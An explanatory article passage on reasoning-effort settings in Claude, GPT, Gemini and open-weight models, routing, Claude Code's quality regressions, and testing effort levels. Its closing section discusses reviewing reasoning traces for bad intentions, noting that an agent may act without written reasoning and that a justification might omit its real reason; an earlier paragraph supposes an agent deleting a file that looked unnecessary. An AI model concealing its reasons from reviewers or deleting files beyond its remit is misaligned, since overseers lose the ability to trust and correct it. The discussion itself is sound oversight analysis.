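Adding the instruction "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message also discourages thinking on that turn, although Anthropic warns that this is unreliable with Haiku 5.5.

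Switching effort levels during a conversation adds a cost, because the service writes the effort level into the prompt and can no longer reuse the text it has cached. In one of Anthropic's examples, the second request reads 3,546 tokens from the cache. The third request lowers the effort from medium to low, and the service has to process all 3,546 again. If cached text is 90% cheaper, as in the earlier cost example, those tokens cost at least ten times as much for this request. A newer setting, still in beta, changes the effort for individual messages and leaves the cache intact.

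OpenAI offers a similar scale, from "none" to "max", but the available levels vary by model. GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept "none", and GPT-6.1 Sol accepts neither "none" nor "minimal" and defaults to "medium". Within each level, OpenAI's models also use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. According to LangChain's *reasoning effort*, a reference page for a widely used programming library, changing the main effort setting partway through a conversation invalidates OpenAI's cache too. With GPT-6 models, customers can avoid this by adding an update to the conversation itself. The response then still reports the original level, so a customer studying the effect has to record the change separately.

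Google's Gemini models adjust how much they reason to the complexity of the request, which *Gemini thinking* calls dynamic thinking. Customers set a thinking level, which the *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes as a limit on the depth of reasoning. The levels are "relative allowances", and even the lowest, "minimal", doesn't guarantee that thinking is off. According to Google Cloud, customers cannot turn thinking off for Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

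Gemini 2.5 and earlier models let customers control thinking more directly, by setting an upper limit on thinking tokens. If the customer set no limit, the model adjusted how much it thought, up to 8,192 tokens. Firerun's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026) reports that requests to Gemini 4 Hydrogen fail if they include the old token limit. In October 2026, Google also began replacing the "Extended Thinking" option in its consumer app with low, medium and high thinking levels, according to GadgetBond's *Google rolls out three new thinking levels to Gemini* (2026).

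Qwen3 lets the user decide whether the model thinks. Adding "/no_think" to the latest message switches thinking off, according to *Reasoning effort* by Doubleword, a company that hosts open-weight models. Whoever runs the model can also set an exact token limit, as earlier sections described. By contrast, Tinfoil, another hosting company, lists the open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 as always reasoning. An operator with the weights could still insert the end-of-thinking marker by hand, but a hosting company's customers would depend on the settings it provides.

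| Model | Default level | Can the customer turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | High | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Max | No |

Level names are not comparable between companies, since each company defines them for its own models. Even within one model family, "medium" may mean a different amount of reasoning after an update.

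### Routing between models

A product can also choose between models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router worked like a gate, except that a wrong decision could change the model as well as the amount of thinking. The router failed for part of launch day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the failure had made GPT-5 seem much less capable and that OpenAI would change how the router chose between models. He did not give an error rate, so his statement does not show how much quality fell.

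Google's Orchestrator feature can switch between Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Carbon, another Gemini model, several times in one programming session (杨, 2026, *谷歌发布 Gemini 4 Hydrogen 模型*). On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, Orchestrator came close to Carbon's success rate while using 24% less of the user's quota on average and finishing 19% faster. These savings come from choosing between models, so they don't measure how well either model decides when to think.

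### What the companies do not publish

It is not publicly known whether any of these products uses a confidence threshold like DEER's. Anthropic's guide mentions Claude's "thinking threshold" but doesn't define the term or specify what the model compares with the threshold. The phrase may just be shorthand for how readily Claude thinks.

If a deployed model skips thinking on an easy question, the cause could be a separate gate, an activation probe, or training that rewards short answers, as in AdaptThink. Customers can't tell which from the model's behaviour, because all three could produce the same reply and customers see too little of the process.

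The guides also don't show how much accuracy adaptive thinking loses. AWS says it "reliably drives better performance" than a fixed token budget, but gives no test results. In the earlier version of its guide, Anthropic warned that instructions to think less may reduce quality. It recommended first lowering the effort level, which it called "a calibrated control", but didn't say what the control was calibrated against.

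On an index of general ability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Hydrogen scores 51 at its default effort level of high and 54 at xhigh, according to 杨. This suggests that the default gives up some performance, but the difference between two averages isn't enough to determine how many tasks the model solves at xhigh and fails at high, or to identify the requests on which it thought too little.

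### Lower effort in Claude Code

The best-documented case of a lower default reducing quality involves Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026 with high effort as the default. Some users found that the model thought so long that the program seemed frozen. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, medium effort did slightly worse in internal tests but was much faster on most tasks, avoided the occasional very long waits, and let users do more within their usage limits. Anthropic made medium the default on March 4.

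Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see, but most people kept the default. Fortune (2026) reported that Pro plan customers could not change the level in the desktop version of Claude or in Cowork, a related product. On April 7, Anthropic restored the default to high effort and called lowering it "the wrong tradeoff". It later set the default to xhigh for Claude Opus 4.7.

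This is good evidence that lower effort hurt some users, since Anthropic had measured a small loss itself and had a commercial reason to keep the cheaper default. It is weaker evidence of how large the loss was, because Anthropic gave no figures for failed tasks. Anthropic also did not say whether Claude was skipping its reasoning more often or ending it sooner.

A second fault overlapped with the lower default. From March 26, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it instead deleted older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude no longer had the reasons for its earlier edits, repeated itself and chose tools oddly. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. Complaints from before March 26 cannot be due to the bug, but later ones could be due to either the bug or the lower default.

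On April 16, Anthropic made a third change, instructing Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in its final response. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of tests. When it later ran a broader set, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the limits on April 20. The limits may have cut useful reasoning, since a model can reason in its visible text, but Anthropic does not say that this caused the drop.

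The faults were hard to find partly because they affected different users at different times. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce them at first, and early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. A customer who relies only on the vendor's tests could therefore miss a drop in quality that affects their work.

### Testing a thinking setting

Anthropic advises customers to run a representative sample of their requests with and without a change, then compare quality, speed, token use and how often Claude thinks. Token counts are a better measure of thinking than the presence of a thinking block, because a block from Claude Fable 5 may contain only a summary of the short remarks the model makes between tool calls. Gemini also returns an encrypted record of its thinking even when it has barely thought.

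Quality is harder to compare. Customers cannot cut a trace and compare it with its own completion, as Dong and colleagues do. They have to run each task again at a different effort level, and some answers will change by chance. A second run at the higher level shows roughly how many. Suppose a company takes 500 tasks with known answers and gets these invented results:

| Run | Correct answers | Lost since the first run | Gained since the first run |
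|---|---|---|---|
| High effort, first run | 400 | – | – |
| High effort, second run | 400 | 15 | 15 |
| Medium effort | 390 | 35 | 25 |

Average accuracy falls by only 2 points at medium effort, from 80% to 78%. However, medium effort loses 20 more correct answers than the second run at high effort does, or 4% of all tasks. This 4% is a rough estimate of the losses due to lower effort, and it is twice the drop in average accuracy.

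The company could also apply the binomial test from earlier. With a limit of 5% and an error level of 0.05, the test allows at most 16 losses in 500 tasks. Medium effort clearly fails, and the second run at high effort only just passes, so chance alone accounts for most of the allowed losses. Running each task several times and taking the most common result would reduce this noise but make the test more expensive. Any small group of hard tasks still needs its own limit.

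#### Comparing with a token limit

A static budget often did as well as more complicated rules, so it is worth including in any comparison. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this easily.

With closed models, an output cap is a poor substitute for early exit because the customer can end up paying for an empty reply. OpenAI recommends that customers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting. Google advises customers who want to reduce cost to lower the thinking level instead of capping output. A customer could resend requests that hit the cap with thinking turned off, where the model allows it, but would pay for both attempts.

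Comparing each effort level with the lowest one the model accepts is more practical. If low effort answers at least as many of the customer's own tasks correctly as medium, the extra reasoning isn't worth paying for. This comparison doesn't show how a static budget would perform, because the model still adapts its reasoning within each level.

Customers of closed models probably can't build their own stopping rule. Even EAT needs the text of the reasoning trace, and AWS omits Claude's thinking text from responses by default and offers at most a summary.

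#### When to test again

An app's thinking level can change even when the customer's code does not. An app that never set a level received medium effort from Gemini 3.8 Flash but gets high effort after moving to Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Firerun points out that this slows replies and raises the bill without causing an error message. At Hydrogen's price of $7.50 per million output tokens, an extra 500 thinking tokens on each of a million requests would cost $3,750.

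The default effort level can also drop from one model to the next. A customer who switches from Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 without setting the level goes from high to medium. The newer model may do better at medium than the older one did at high, but it is safer to set the level explicitly and test again whenever the model changes.

Customers should also repeat the test when their requests change, because certified stopping rules often exceeded their limits on new tasks. Nobody has published the same test for vendors' effort levels, but a level that works well for short customer questions may not suit a new product that analyses contracts.

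### Tools, long tasks and writing

Nearly all the evidence on early exit comes from questions with one short answer. Very little of it covers models that use tools or work for hours, though vendors recommend adaptive thinking for this kind of work. Peng and colleagues tested GLOBE on questions that required tools, but these still had a final answer to check.

An agent makes many decisions during a task, and a mistake in one can affect all the later ones. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of steps because it stops its reasoning too early, the errors are independent, and it never corrects them. The chance of at least one error is 18% over 20 steps and 63% over 100. Real agents can sometimes recover, for example when their code fails a test. Other errors, such as deleting a file that looked unnecessary, are harder to notice.

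A few extra seconds of thought at the right step in an agent's task could save a lot of later work, so counting the tokens saved at each step is misleading. A study of agents would need to compare the total tokens used to complete each task, including repeated attempts. An output cap on each request doesn't limit this total, because the agent can make any number of requests.

Claude's thinking is also uneven within a task. According to Anthropic, Claude typically does most of its reasoning in the first request after a new user message. It can skip thinking on later requests that only process a tool's result, even at max effort, and it tends to think less per request as the conversation grows. This could be efficient if the plan is already sound, but an unexpected tool result may need more thought than the first request did. Anthropic gives no figures for how often Claude recognises such cases.

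The Claude Code bug gives some indication of how much later steps depend on earlier reasoning, since users noticed when the software deleted it. But Claude had already finished that reasoning, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if Claude had stopped thinking too soon.

Software around the model can also end a task early. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, developers can label a message as commentary or a final answer. OpenAI warns that if a program drops these labels, the system can treat an introductory remark as the final answer. Anyone investigating an unfinished task has to rule out this kind of fault before attributing the failure to too little reasoning.

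Open-ended writing, such as an essay or a legal summary, has no single correct answer, so a trial answer can't settle in the same way. Extra reasoning might improve the structure or catch a missing point without changing the conclusion. Evaluators could ask readers to compare drafts from two effort levels, without telling them which is which, and count how often they clearly prefer the one with more reasoning. Because readers disagree, the test would again need a comparison between two drafts from the same level.

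### Reading reasoning to check a model

Some people read a model's reasoning to look for mistakes or signs of bad intentions, and adaptive thinking makes this both easier and harder. Shorter traces contain less performative reasoning for a reviewer to read through. But the model may skip thinking on a step that matters, leaving no trace to review. Even at Claude's highest effort level, an agent could act on a tool's result without any written reasoning for that action. The lack of a trace doesn't show that the decision was simple, and a later explanation isn't a reliable record of how the model made it. Customers of closed models often see only a summary or nothing at all, so the missing traces matter most to the companies that run the models and can read the full text. For actions that are hard to undo, a reviewer could require a written justification before the agent proceeds, though it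 might leave out the real reason for the action.
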